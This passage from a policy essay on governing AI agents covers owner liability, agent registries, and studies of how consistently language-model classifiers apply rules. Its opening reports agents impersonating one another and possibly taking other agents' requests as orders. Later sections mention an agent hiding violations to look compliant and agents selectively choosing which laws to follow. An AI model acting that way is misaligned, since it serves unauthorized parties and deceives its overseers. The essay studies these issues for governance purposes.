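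These orders were backed only by names the senders had chosen for themselves. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents posted keys for signing their messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same sender, but not that the sender had any right to give orders. METR thinks the agents may have taken one another's requests as instructions. One researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in certain cases.

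The weavers support a dyer only if her rulings suit them well enough. These agents seem to have demanded less of their coordinator, although they had similar goals and may have followed it because it was useful. If other agents behave the same way, a classification institution may easily get them to follow it, and an impostor may replace it about as easily.

### Why not sue the owner?

Some lawyers would hold people responsible for what their software does instead of trying to discipline the software. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law. DeMott calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user." A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for somebody else and who can owe damages, which requires assets. Software can't be a legal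 agent, however independently it operates, because it is not a person.

DeMott would still borrow the doctrine of apparent authority. If a business leads customers to believe that someone can act for it, it may have to honor what that person agrees to, even if that person disobeyed its instructions. The same principle could stop a company from disowning its bot's promises. Mik replies that this may be unnecessary, since the user of a tool is already liable for it. She also doubts that customers see a bot and its company as separate parties. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website.

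If this is right, sanctions between agents may add little. An agent with no money cannot pay a fine, and boycotting an agent matters only because its owner loses business. Damages could deter cheating instead. If a cheated weaver could recover the 60 she paid, the seller, who saves 35 by cheating, would gain nothing from it as long as victims recovered their money at least about 58 percent of the time.

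But victims can recover only if they can find the owner and the claim is worth pursuing. If one in ten succeeded, cheating would cost the seller 6 on average. An agent could also take one cent from each of ten million people, none of whom would sue over so little. A regulator might eventually act, but other agents could stop dealing with the offender within seconds.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, are mainly concerned with finding an agent's owner. They argue that without new technical systems, courts will be unable to trace responsibility through large numbers of agents. If the law made owners strictly liable anyway, they would face risks they could not manage or insure against, and might stop using agents.

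Leibo and colleagues consider a harder case, in which an agent has no identifiable owner. They compare it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software if the agent had a stable address, such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic key. The court would not have to think the agent was conscious. DeMott's side could answer that such agents are still mostly hypothetical, and that a court could order a hosting company to shut one down without treating the agent as a person.

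Liability seems the better remedy for large losses with a known defendant, and refusal to deal seems better for small, frequent wrongs. Chan and colleagues don't treat the two as competing remedies. The same link between an agent and its owner that makes a boycott effective would also let a victim identify whom to sue.

### What exists so far

Blycha and colleagues describe a growing set of tools for identifying agents, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, and for passing messages between them, such as the Agent2Agent protocol. These tools can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

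The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register each agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. Software would check the agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms as it acted, and revocation would end all its authority.

| Proposal | What happens to an offender | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and certificates (Chan and colleagues) | Others can refuse it once its certificate is revoked | Companies use some of the parts, but there is no common system |
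| Governance graph (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | A central program restricts what it can do | Tested in simulated markets |
| AULA (Blycha and colleagues) | It loses its legal authority to act | A design whose empirical validation is still an open question |
| Legal personhood for some agents (Leibo and colleagues) | A court seizes its funds or stops its software | A proposal |

Ruan looked for 64 governance functions among agents that run on OpenClaw, the software behind many of Moltbook's users, and found at most 19 percent of them. The figure depends heavily on Ruan's choice of functions, which come from a sociological theory of what every society needs. But Ruan's finding that developers had built a lot of technical infrastructure and almost no active governance is plausible.

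One likely reason, according to Chan and colleagues, is that agent identifiers are of little use until other parties recognize them, so no company has much reason to adopt them first. By contrast, a company benefits immediately from monitoring its own agents or undoing their mistakes, even if nobody else does the same.

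## Do language models classify conduct consistently enough?

Language models classify conduct fairly consistently when the rule is clear, but when it is vague, different models often disagree, and rewording a question can change the answer. They are therefore probably consistent enough for decentralized enforcement if everyone relies on one published ruling, but not if each enforcer asks its own model.

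### From a rule to a label

A language-model classifier receives a rule and a description of conduct, both in ordinary words. In the yarn town, the rule might be "yarn more than four days late is a breach," and the description might be "the seller used a cheaper carrier and the yarn arrived after five days." The model also receives an instruction to answer "breach" or "permitted."

The model then calculates how likely each next word is. Suppose "breach" gets 0.72, "permitted" gets 0.24, and all other words share the remaining 0.04. The operator can take the more likely label, or count only the two labels and report a 75 percent probability of breach. But many systems choose the next word at random according to these probabilities, so the same question would get "permitted" about one time in four. Setting the "temperature," which controls this randomness, to zero should make the model always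 choose the most likely word.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) points out that numbers like this 75 percent measure how likely a model is to produce a word, not how likely its answer is to be correct. To find out how often the labels are correct, an operator has to compare them with cases that people have already decided.

Some models write out their reasoning before giving a label. The label depends partly on that reasoning, so a second run can produce different reasoning and a different label.

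OpenAI released a classifier of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. Anyone can download it in a larger or smaller version. In one software package, described on the documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the operator supplies a written policy, the model reasons about a text, and its reply ends with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE." Older classifiers learn a rule from thousands of labeled examples, so a new rule requires new examples and more training. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator only has to edit the policy, much as the dyer can announce a new limit on Monday. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it to developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier, or who care more about good, explainable labels than about speed.

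### How accurate is it?

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model had to apply several policies to each text at once. An answer counted as correct only if every label matched OpenAI's own.

| Model | Texts with every label correct |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal classifier | 52.2% |
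| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger version | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | 43.6% |
| GPT-5, in its reasoning mode | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss, the larger general model behind gpt-oss-safeguard | 32.5% |

This scoring method is strict. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that labeled each one correctly 86 percent of the time would get all five right only about 47 percent of the time. OpenAI does not report the number of policies, so we can't calculate the accuracy on a single policy.

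On two public tests of harmful content, the larger version scored 82.9 and 79.3 percent on F1, a measure that falls when a classifier misses violations or flags harmless text. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. The model is also slow and expensive to run on everything, so OpenAI first uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal version checks.

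These scores measure agreement with OpenAI's labels, but the weavers need to be able to predict each ruling and all get the same one. They can tolerate many rulings they disagree with, since r has to be only 0.11 in the earlier example.

### Asking again, and asking differently

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, wrote 500 questions based on real cases. Each question gave the facts and both sides' arguments and asked which party should win. They put each question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 several times. Each model sometimes changed its answer, even with the temperature set to zero.

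*Rating Roulette* (2025) found similar inconsistency when language models rated the quality of writing. Turning off the randomness made a model repeat its rating, but the ratings then agreed less with human judges' ratings. An operator may therefore have to give up some accuracy to get repeatable answers.

Differences between repeated runs matter less if the operator runs the classifier once for each complaint and publishes the result, because the weavers can then all act on the same ruling. But the seller needs an answer before he chooses a carrier. If he describes his plan to the classifier and gets "permitted," a later run on the weaver's complaint may still return "breach."

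The seller and the weaver will also describe the delivery differently. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested the effect of wording by generating 2,000 paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found that wording considerably affected the answers across several models and several ways of reading those answers.

Purushothama and colleagues used fewer wordings but many more cases. They asked 15 models whether the policy covered each of 138 imaginary insurance claims. They worded each question in nine ways, for instance by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes," or by asking whether the model disagreed that the policy covered the claim. Models gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim.

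The test is partly unfair, because a question such as "do you disagree that John is not covered?" confuses people too. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the answers were unanimous for only a third of the items. GPT-4 did better than most, giving the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings for 68 of the 138 claims.

The researchers also compared the models with about 1,340 people who had judged the same claims. With the best wording, and a cutoff chosen to fit the human answers, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority view 83 percent of the time. Always guessing "covered" would have been right 61 percent of the time. In one claim, an artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favored "covered," but only 17 percent of people judged the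 damage to be covered.

These results probably exaggerate the problem for a classifier in use today. Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, and GPT-4, the most capable of them, dates from 2023. An operator can also use the same wording of the question every time. He has less control over the description of the conduct, which usually comes from someone with an interest in the outcome, who may word it to mislead the classifier.

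### Do different models agree?

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models agree about rules written for AI. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and asked five freely available models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those, in over 85 percent.

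Even if each of the five models independently departed from the usual reading only 13 percent of the time, at least one would dissent in about half of the cases. Still, many of the rules were hard to apply. One of the worst required a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality." It is unclear whether a soup recipe breaks that rule by leaving out equality or whether the rule doesn't apply to recipes.

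Telling all five models how to interpret a rule, for example narrowly or broadly, usually reduced the disagreement. He and colleagues also had another model rewrite five rules. They then measured disagreement among 12 ways of reading each rule, on a scale from 0 (all the readings give the same result) to 1 (the readings split evenly).

| Original rule | Score | Rewritten rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
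| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other listed rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |

Most of the seven people who compared the old and new versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the first rewritten rule plainly requires less, because a text can avoid condoning torture without opposing it, as a soup recipe does. All 12 readings also came from a single model, so the scores don't show that models from different companies would agree about the new rules.

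Disagreement can be much larger when there is no rule at all. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models made 158,388 decisions about how to advise someone who could break a contract for a better offer and fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. All the models correctly calculated when breaking the contract would be profitable, so arithmetic errors did not cause the disagreement. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised the rate for Claude Opus 4.1 by 24.4 percentage points and lowered it for Gemini 2.5 Pro by 21 points.

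The experiment shows how a model's training can fill a gap that the rule leaves open, though Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, and the question called for advice instead of a ruling. Rizner suggests that parties who expect AI to help with decisions name a "model of record" in advance.

A more recent study found much more agreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), 26 models and three trained examiners graded the same 15 essays from the Thai bar exam. The models and the examiners largely agreed where the grading rules settled the question. Where the rules did not settle it, one examiner interpreted them differently from the other two, and 22 of the 26 models graded in line with the majority's reading or close to it.

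This was a small study of one exam, but it suggests that models sometimes share a default reading even where experts are divided. Shared defaults would help people coordinate, but they also make agreement among 22 models much weaker evidence than agreement among 22 independent experts. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a single answer can hide the competing readings at the center of a legal dispute, such as one over whether an ambulance counts as a "vehicle" under a park's ban on vehicles. Someone who consulted only the models about the Thai essays might never learn that an examiner had a coherent case for the other grade.

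### Are human judges more consistent?

People also disagree a good deal in their judgments. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, the models' answers varied far less than the people's.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a similar result from an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner. In one test, human judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made mistakes about the facts or the law, while the models applied the rules correctly every time.

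The type of question probably explains much of why models were so reliable here and so unreliable for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme. Posner's test had rules that led to a correct answer, and Katz and Zamir's cases set a legal rule against a sense of justice. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose hard questions with arguments on both sides, where a slight variation in a model's calculation could change its answer. They did not ask human judges to decide the same questions twice, so we can't say that people would have been more consistent.

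The models in Katz and Zamir's study were consistent partly because they were rigid. They ignored the law when told to decide by justice and mostly ignored justice when told to follow the law, whereas the human participants balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them only somewhat more flexible.

The weavers might like a rigid classifier because they could easily predict it. But it would classify a late delivery as a breach even if the seller had stopped to help an injured traveler, and the weavers would have to give up a week's yarn over something they would have forgiven. Real weavers would probably get tired of this, although in Hadfield and Weingast's model it wouldn't lower r, which depends only on the wrongs that the institution fails to condemn.

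### Who the parties are, and who made the model

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an imaginary appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The defendant's character influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which mainly followed precedent, as law students had. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

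This is good evidence that GPT-4o can ignore a sympathetic story, but it comes from a single case. A test of sympathy would also miss other forms of bias, such as treating people differently because of their religion or nationality. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard a standard test of social stereotypes, and the larger version correctly answered 93 percent of the ambiguous questions and 95 percent of those with a clear answer. But the test did not check whether the model would label the same message differently if the sender had another name.

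None of these experiments shows whether a model favors the company that made it. Rizner found large differences between companies' models, but none of those companies was a party to his imaginary contract. A researcher could test for favoritism by submitting the same complaint many times, changing only whether the accused is the model's maker or a competitor. If the maker won more often, the classifier would not be neutral.

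### When a new version arrives

Additional training can change a model's rulings, so a new version may not decide cases as the old one did. In OpenAI's test, the larger general model got every label right for 32.5 percent of the texts, and the version with extra training in reading policies did so for 46.3 percent, so the two must have labeled at least 13.8 percent of the texts differently. Purushothama and colleagues tested one of Meta's Llama models before and after it had learned to follow instructions. It classed 80 of the 138 insurance claims as covered before that training and none afterwards.

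A new version may be better, as OpenAI's was, but the weavers would have to relearn what to expect from it. An operator can avoid this by downloading a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard and continuing to use the same copy, though that copy will keep making the same mistakes. Keeping the same version is harder with a model that runs only on its maker's computers, because the maker can replace or withdraw it.

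### Can anyone learn from the reasons?

When the dyer explains a ruling, the weavers use her reasons to predict the next one, which works only if those reasons are connected to how she decides. Posner said in his lecture that an AI model gives plausible legal arguments, but that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions." Legal realists have long said much the same about human judges.

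OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't match the policy the model is supposed to apply. If an operator published that reasoning, a seller might follow a rule that isn't in the policy.

Katz and Zamir found that when models were instructed to follow the law, their reasons and decisions were consistent in mostly ignoring justice. Neither requiring reasons nor supplying precedents changed the decisions much. In Posner and Saran's study, however, precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. Perhaps precedents made little difference in Katz and Zamir's study because the models were already following the written rule so closely.

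In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including Hadfield (2026), discuss giving AI systems collections of earlier decisions to reason from. They think today's systems can't yet make the complex normative judgments this requires. For instance, to apply a ruling about a late delivery of yarn to a late delivery of dye, a classifier has to decide which similarities matter.

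A fairly simple experiment could test directly whether a classifier's reasons help people predict its rulings. Researchers could show one group its past rulings with the reasons, show another group the rulings alone, and ask both to predict new rulings. If the first group did no better, the reasons would be of little use to the weavers. None of these studies included such a test. People who can easily consult a classifier depend less on its reasons than the weavers do, because they can submit a planned action and see its label. They would still face the problems with repetition and wording.

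### Ten enforcers and one rule

Suppose ten companies each run their own classifier to decide whether to stop dealing with a seller. Each classifier gives the ruling that the rule's author intended 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. In the other 40 percent of cases, at least one company acts against the author's intent. With a hundred companies, all of them would be right less than 1 percent of the time.

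If the ten companies instead look up one published ruling from one such classifier, they never disagree, but they are all wrong 5 percent of the time.

Real models fall in between, because they share some of their mistakes. Suppose all ten misclassify the same 3 percent of cases, and each makes enough separate mistakes on the rest to bring its overall accuracy down to 95 percent.

| | Independent mistakes | Some shared mistakes | One published ruling |
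|---|---|---|---|
| All ten are right | 60% | 79% | 95% |
| They disagree | 40% | 18% | 0% |
| All ten are wrong | Almost 0% | 3% | 5% |

Independent classifiers work better than the published ruling if refusals from any eight of the ten companies are enough to deter the seller. They will produce enough refusals in about 99 percent of the cases where he deserves them, compared with 95 percent for the published ruling. An innocent seller is also safer with independent classifiers, as he was with weavers who made independent mistakes. The published ruling would wrongly cut him off from all ten companies in one case out of 20.

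But independent mistakes cause the same problem that ambiguous rulings caused for the weavers. When one company keeps trading with a seller the others have refused, the others can't easily tell whether its classifier made a mistake or the company has stopped supporting the rule. A published ruling prevents this confusion, because a company that ignores it can't blame its own classifier.

The ten companies could also combine their classifiers and publish the majority answer. If the classifiers' mistakes were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong. With the shared mistakes in the example, it would still be wrong at least 3 percent of the time, however many similar models the companies added.

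## Who should run an AI classifier, and how would its errors be corrected?

The best body to run an AI classifier is probably one that doesn't build the agents or profit from the rulings, and whose decisions people can appeal. Most proposals for such bodies have not yet been put into practice. The number of errors the body would have to correct depends heavily on whether it scans all conduct or rules only on complaints.

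### Scanning everything or waiting for complaints

Suppose 1 act in 1,000 is forbidden, and the classifier catches 99 percent of forbidden acts but wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted ones. It could scan a million acts, or it could rule on 900 complaints, a third of which are valid.

| | Scanning a million acts | Ruling on 900 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | 1,000 | 300 |
| Correctly condemned | 990 | 297 |
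| Wrongly condemned | 9,990 | 6 |
| Share of condemned acts that were forbidden | 9% | 98% |

An AI classifier does badly when it scans all conduct, because nearly all acts are permitted and even a low error rate produces ten false findings of a violation for each correct one. It does better when it rules only on complaints, because somebody has already picked out conduct that looks wrong.

The 98 percent is optimistic, because people complain about doubtful cases. If the classifier wrongly upheld 10 percent of unsound complaints, the figure would fall to 83 percent. Agents could also file complaints with almost no effort. If only 1 complaint in 100 were sound, half of the condemned acts would be innocent even at the original error rate. A deposit that unsuccessful complainants lose would help discourage unsound complaints, much as the risk of a penalty discouraged weak lawsuits in Athens.

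Complaints also miss wrongs that nobody notices, such as tiny thefts from millions of people. The classifier could scan for these if a flag only opened a case. If a second check had the same error rates but its mistakes were independent of the first check's, about 91 percent of the acts that failed both checks would really be forbidden. Running the same model twice would help much less.

### When thousands of agents act on one mistake

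An honest seller with 1,000 customers might earn 25 a week from each. If every customer's agent judges him separately and 1 in 100 gets it wrong, he loses about 250 a week. If they all follow one published ruling that has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, his average loss is the same, but a mistake costs him his whole income of 25,000 a week. He could survive losing 1 percent of his sales, but losing all of them might put him out of business before anyone heard his appeal.

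The institution could therefore delay enforcement while the seller appeals. In the yarn town, delaying the boycott by two weeks lowers the seller's loss from 45 to about 36, which is still more than the 35 he saves by cheating. A third week lowers the loss to about 33, which is less than he saves. For dangerous conduct, agents would have to act first and hear the appeal afterwards.

### Precedents, good and bad

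Published reasons help people predict later rulings and challenge mistaken ones. In human courts, they also create precedents. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how a judge looks for patterns in earlier cases and must sometimes follow decisions she disagrees with. If several readings fit the precedents, she chooses among them on grounds such as justice or policy, and her reasons guide the next judge.

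*Case Repositories* (2023) was an early proposal to guide AI with collections of cases. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) suggests collecting decisions that test the abstract principles in an AI constitution, but describes them as more useful for training and evaluating new models than for governing deployed models in real time.

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, presents a system that uses precedents to make the decisions themselves. The system classifies a post in four steps.

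1. A model extracts the post's main claim and its most suspicious passages.
2. The system finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000.
3. Each case that is similar enough casts one vote for its own label, and the label with the most votes wins.
4. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

Moderators can see which cases decided the outcome, whereas a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. The library also stores the reasons for each earlier decision, though these don't explain why the new post resembles the old ones. In the researchers' test on posts about hostility between men and women, 86.8 percent of the posts given a label deserved it in the best category. This share, called precision, would be lower if violations were rarer among real posts than in the test.

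A wrong precedent can produce more wrong rulings. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written policy, a borderline request and three past cases nearly identical to the request. In one request, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed an advertised feature. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the refund in all six tries when the past cases were marked "deny," and granted it in all six when the researchers changed only those marks to "approve." Across 65 borderline requests, this change raised DeepSeek's approval rate by about 42 percentage points.

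The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the researchers removed the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 percentage points less often when shown past cases that deserved approval than when shown cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the requests looked weak by comparison. The effect was about as large for requests that human reviewers would have approved as for those they would have denied, so the model wasn't simply correcting its own errors.

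These were close calls, and the researchers changed all three recorded decisions at once. A single wrong precedent among several correct ones might matter less. Still, an institution would be wise to add a ruling to its library only after the time for appeal has passed. If it later reverses the ruling, it should recheck the decisions that relied on that ruling.

### Versions, hearings and appeals

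Before switching to a new model, the institution could run it on past cases and publish a list of the rulings that would change. It should also judge each act by the model version in force when the act took place. Blycha and colleagues propose an architecture that similarly applies the legislation and court decisions in force at the time of each act.

Keeping the model fixed is not enough if the case library can change. Lu and colleagues simulated a new policy that changed the correct label for 10,000 of their 50,000 posts, and their system adapts to such changes with the same models. This makes a bad rule easy to correct, but someone with access to the library could also quietly change what is forbidden. The library therefore needs dated, public versions too.

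The accused needs a hearing because a classifier usually has only the information somebody has given it. If the complainant writes the description, the accused should be able to see it and add missing facts. In her talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) cites the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that the first reasons people give tend to be self-serving but that groups reach better decisions when others criticize those reasons. She adds that a constitution makes little sense without institutions to decide who may argue, what evidence counts and how to resolve disagreements.

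Appeals to human reviewers are practical only if there aren't too many of them. A reviewer who handled 50 appeals a day would need about 200 working days for the 9,990 wrongful rulings in the scanning example. The complaints example has only six wrongful rulings. Complainants should be able to appeal as well, or the institution will rarely learn about the violations it has missed. It could also have people recheck a random sample of rulings that nobody has appealed.

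### Who should control it?

An appeal can correct a ruling that misapplied a rule, but if the rule itself is bad, somebody must have the power to change it.

Developers already write the rules for their own models, but Kolt and colleagues object that key choices in this process are often opaque and get too little public input. A developer that ran the classifier would also have to rule on complaints against its own agents. A platform sees more of what its users do and can change its rules quickly, but it has a commercial interest in many of the outcomes.

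A democratic state can offer elections and independent courts. But a government could use a classifier to cut off its critics, and it has police, so it depends less on voluntary enforcers. Professional bodies know their own trades well, though a retailers' association might judge suppliers who have no vote in it.

Hadfield suggests bringing something like a jury of 12 ordinary people into decisions about acceptable AI behavior. Jurors drawn by lot would be hard to bribe in advance. But somebody has to choose the questions, prepare the evidence and maintain the software, and a company that controlled this work might get the decisions it wanted without influencing the jurors. Blycha and colleagues, who propose a registry of agents, list how to govern it as an open question.

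In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, want many legitimate centers of oversight instead of a single point of control. Their proposal can meet Hadfield and Weingast's requirement that each case have one answer, as long as people agree on which body decides which questions. For example, a religious community can set its own dress code while the country's courts decide whether a punishment for breaking it is an assault.

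### Institutions that agents can consult

In the same talk, Hadfield described work with Dylan Hadfield-Menell on institutions that could tell an agent, when it needs to act, how a community would classify its options. A fuller version of the plan would adapt some existing systems, such as the registries of digital fingerprints that platforms use to recognize known images of child abuse. An AI tutor could use a similar registry to identify teaching materials that parents and teachers have approved.

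The plan also calls for new bodies named Model Specification Institutions. A group chosen under established rules, such as a citizens' assembly or an expert panel, would write a specification of acceptable conduct. The institution would publish examples for training agents and a reward model, which is a program that scores conduct. An agent could send an unclear case to a jury, or to a model that predicts how a jury would decide. Real juries would regularly hear cases to keep the predictions accurate. They would need to hear a fair number, because if a jury agreed with 95 of 100 randomly chosen predictions, the true rate of agreement could still be anywhere from about 89 to 98 percent.

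Suppose an agent is choosing suppliers for a retailer, and a local politician urges it to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. A trade association could settle the matter by setting up an institution whose specification forbids giving in to political pressure. If the politician instead accused the supplier of unfair labor practices, the agent would need to find out whether a court had ruled on the accusation, or ask a jury.

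The plan measures competence and compliance separately. An agent is competent if it does nearly as well as one that already knows the community's rules and penalties. It could do this partly by hiding its violations, so the measure of compliance counts all its forbidden acts, punished or not. Published rulings make competence easier to achieve, because an agent that can learn a rule only by breaking it will always incur some penalties.

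The plan also expects agents to punish others. If companies replaced their human buyers with agents that never refused to deal with lawbreakers, suppliers would have less reason to obey the law.

### Leaving it to legislatures and courts

Legal alignment, as Kolt and colleagues call the field, would design AI agents to follow the law, leaving legislatures and courts as the classifiers. An agent selling a product would avoid any claim that would be fraud if a person made it, even if fraud law didn't apply to software. When the law was unclear, the agent would use legal methods such as reasoning from precedent. Developers might have to disclose their models' specifications, test whether their systems obey the law, and report failures.

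One advantage of this approach is that legislatures and courts already exist. At their best, they make rules in public, hear both sides and can correct their own mistakes. When they change the law, what agents should do changes too. But an agent would have to work out which country's law applies, which could depend on where it operates, where its servers are or where the people it affects live. The law also doesn't cover many questions of good conduct, so Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound.

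Strict obedience could also be harmful. Legislators usually expect only partial enforcement, and few people want a self-driving car that refuses to exceed the speed limit in a medical emergency. Kolt and colleagues think a well-designed system would reject laws that support slavery or genocide, but they worry that agents could undermine the law's equal application by choosing which laws to follow.

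Hadfield co-wrote the article on legal alignment, and the two approaches overlap a good deal. They differ most when a case is new. Under legal alignment, each agent predicts for itself what a court would decide, so agents that know the same law may still reach different answers. Such disagreement matters little when an agent is deciding whether it may copy a photograph, but a lot when a thousand agents are deciding whether to boycott somebody. One reasonable way to combine the approaches would be to have a digital institution issue quick provisional rulings that the courts could overturn.

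### Could the enforcers refuse?

Hadfield and Weingast think voluntary enforcement limits abuse, because a classifier whose rulings serve the enforcers badly will lose their support. This check weakens as boycotts get easier. If the weavers could turn to another seller who offered nearly as good a deal, they would support the dyer even if she ignored 99 of every 100 wrongs. An agent built to obey every ruling would support her whatever she did.

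The agent's owner could still switch to another classifier, but an owner who loses almost nothing from each refusal has little reason to read the rulings. Developers would have more influence. If three companies supplied most of the agents, they could end a classifier's power with a software update, so its operator might have to please them more than anyone else.

Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems that never resist the law might create worse problems than systems that sometimes do. But agents that ignored any ruling they disliked would be unreliable enforcers. Developers could instead build agents to refuse only on a few announced grounds, for example if the institution gave no reasons, denied the accused a hearing, or applied a new rule to past conduct. Agents could check these facts fairly easily and would usually reach the same answer, so they would probably all stop enforcing the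 ruling together. These grounds would not help against an unjust rule if the institution followed every procedure correctly.

After Hadfield's talk, an audience member worried that institutions would drift from human control once they needed fewer people to run them. Hadfield replied that agents can be aligned with human institutions without taking part in them, though she accepted that the law had given corporations too much political influence. Her reply addresses who makes the rules, but it doesn't fully answer the worry. If agents did all the enforcing, people would lose the power to withhold cooperation, even if every juror were human.

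People whose cooperation nobody needs would then be in the position of the peasant in Hadfield and Weingast's model. They might include small sellers, workers and anyone without an agent. They would need a right to a hearing, an appeal and a say in who runs the institution, whether or not they were useful to it. Voluntary enforcers would have little reason of their own to defend these rights, so courts and elected governments would probably have to.
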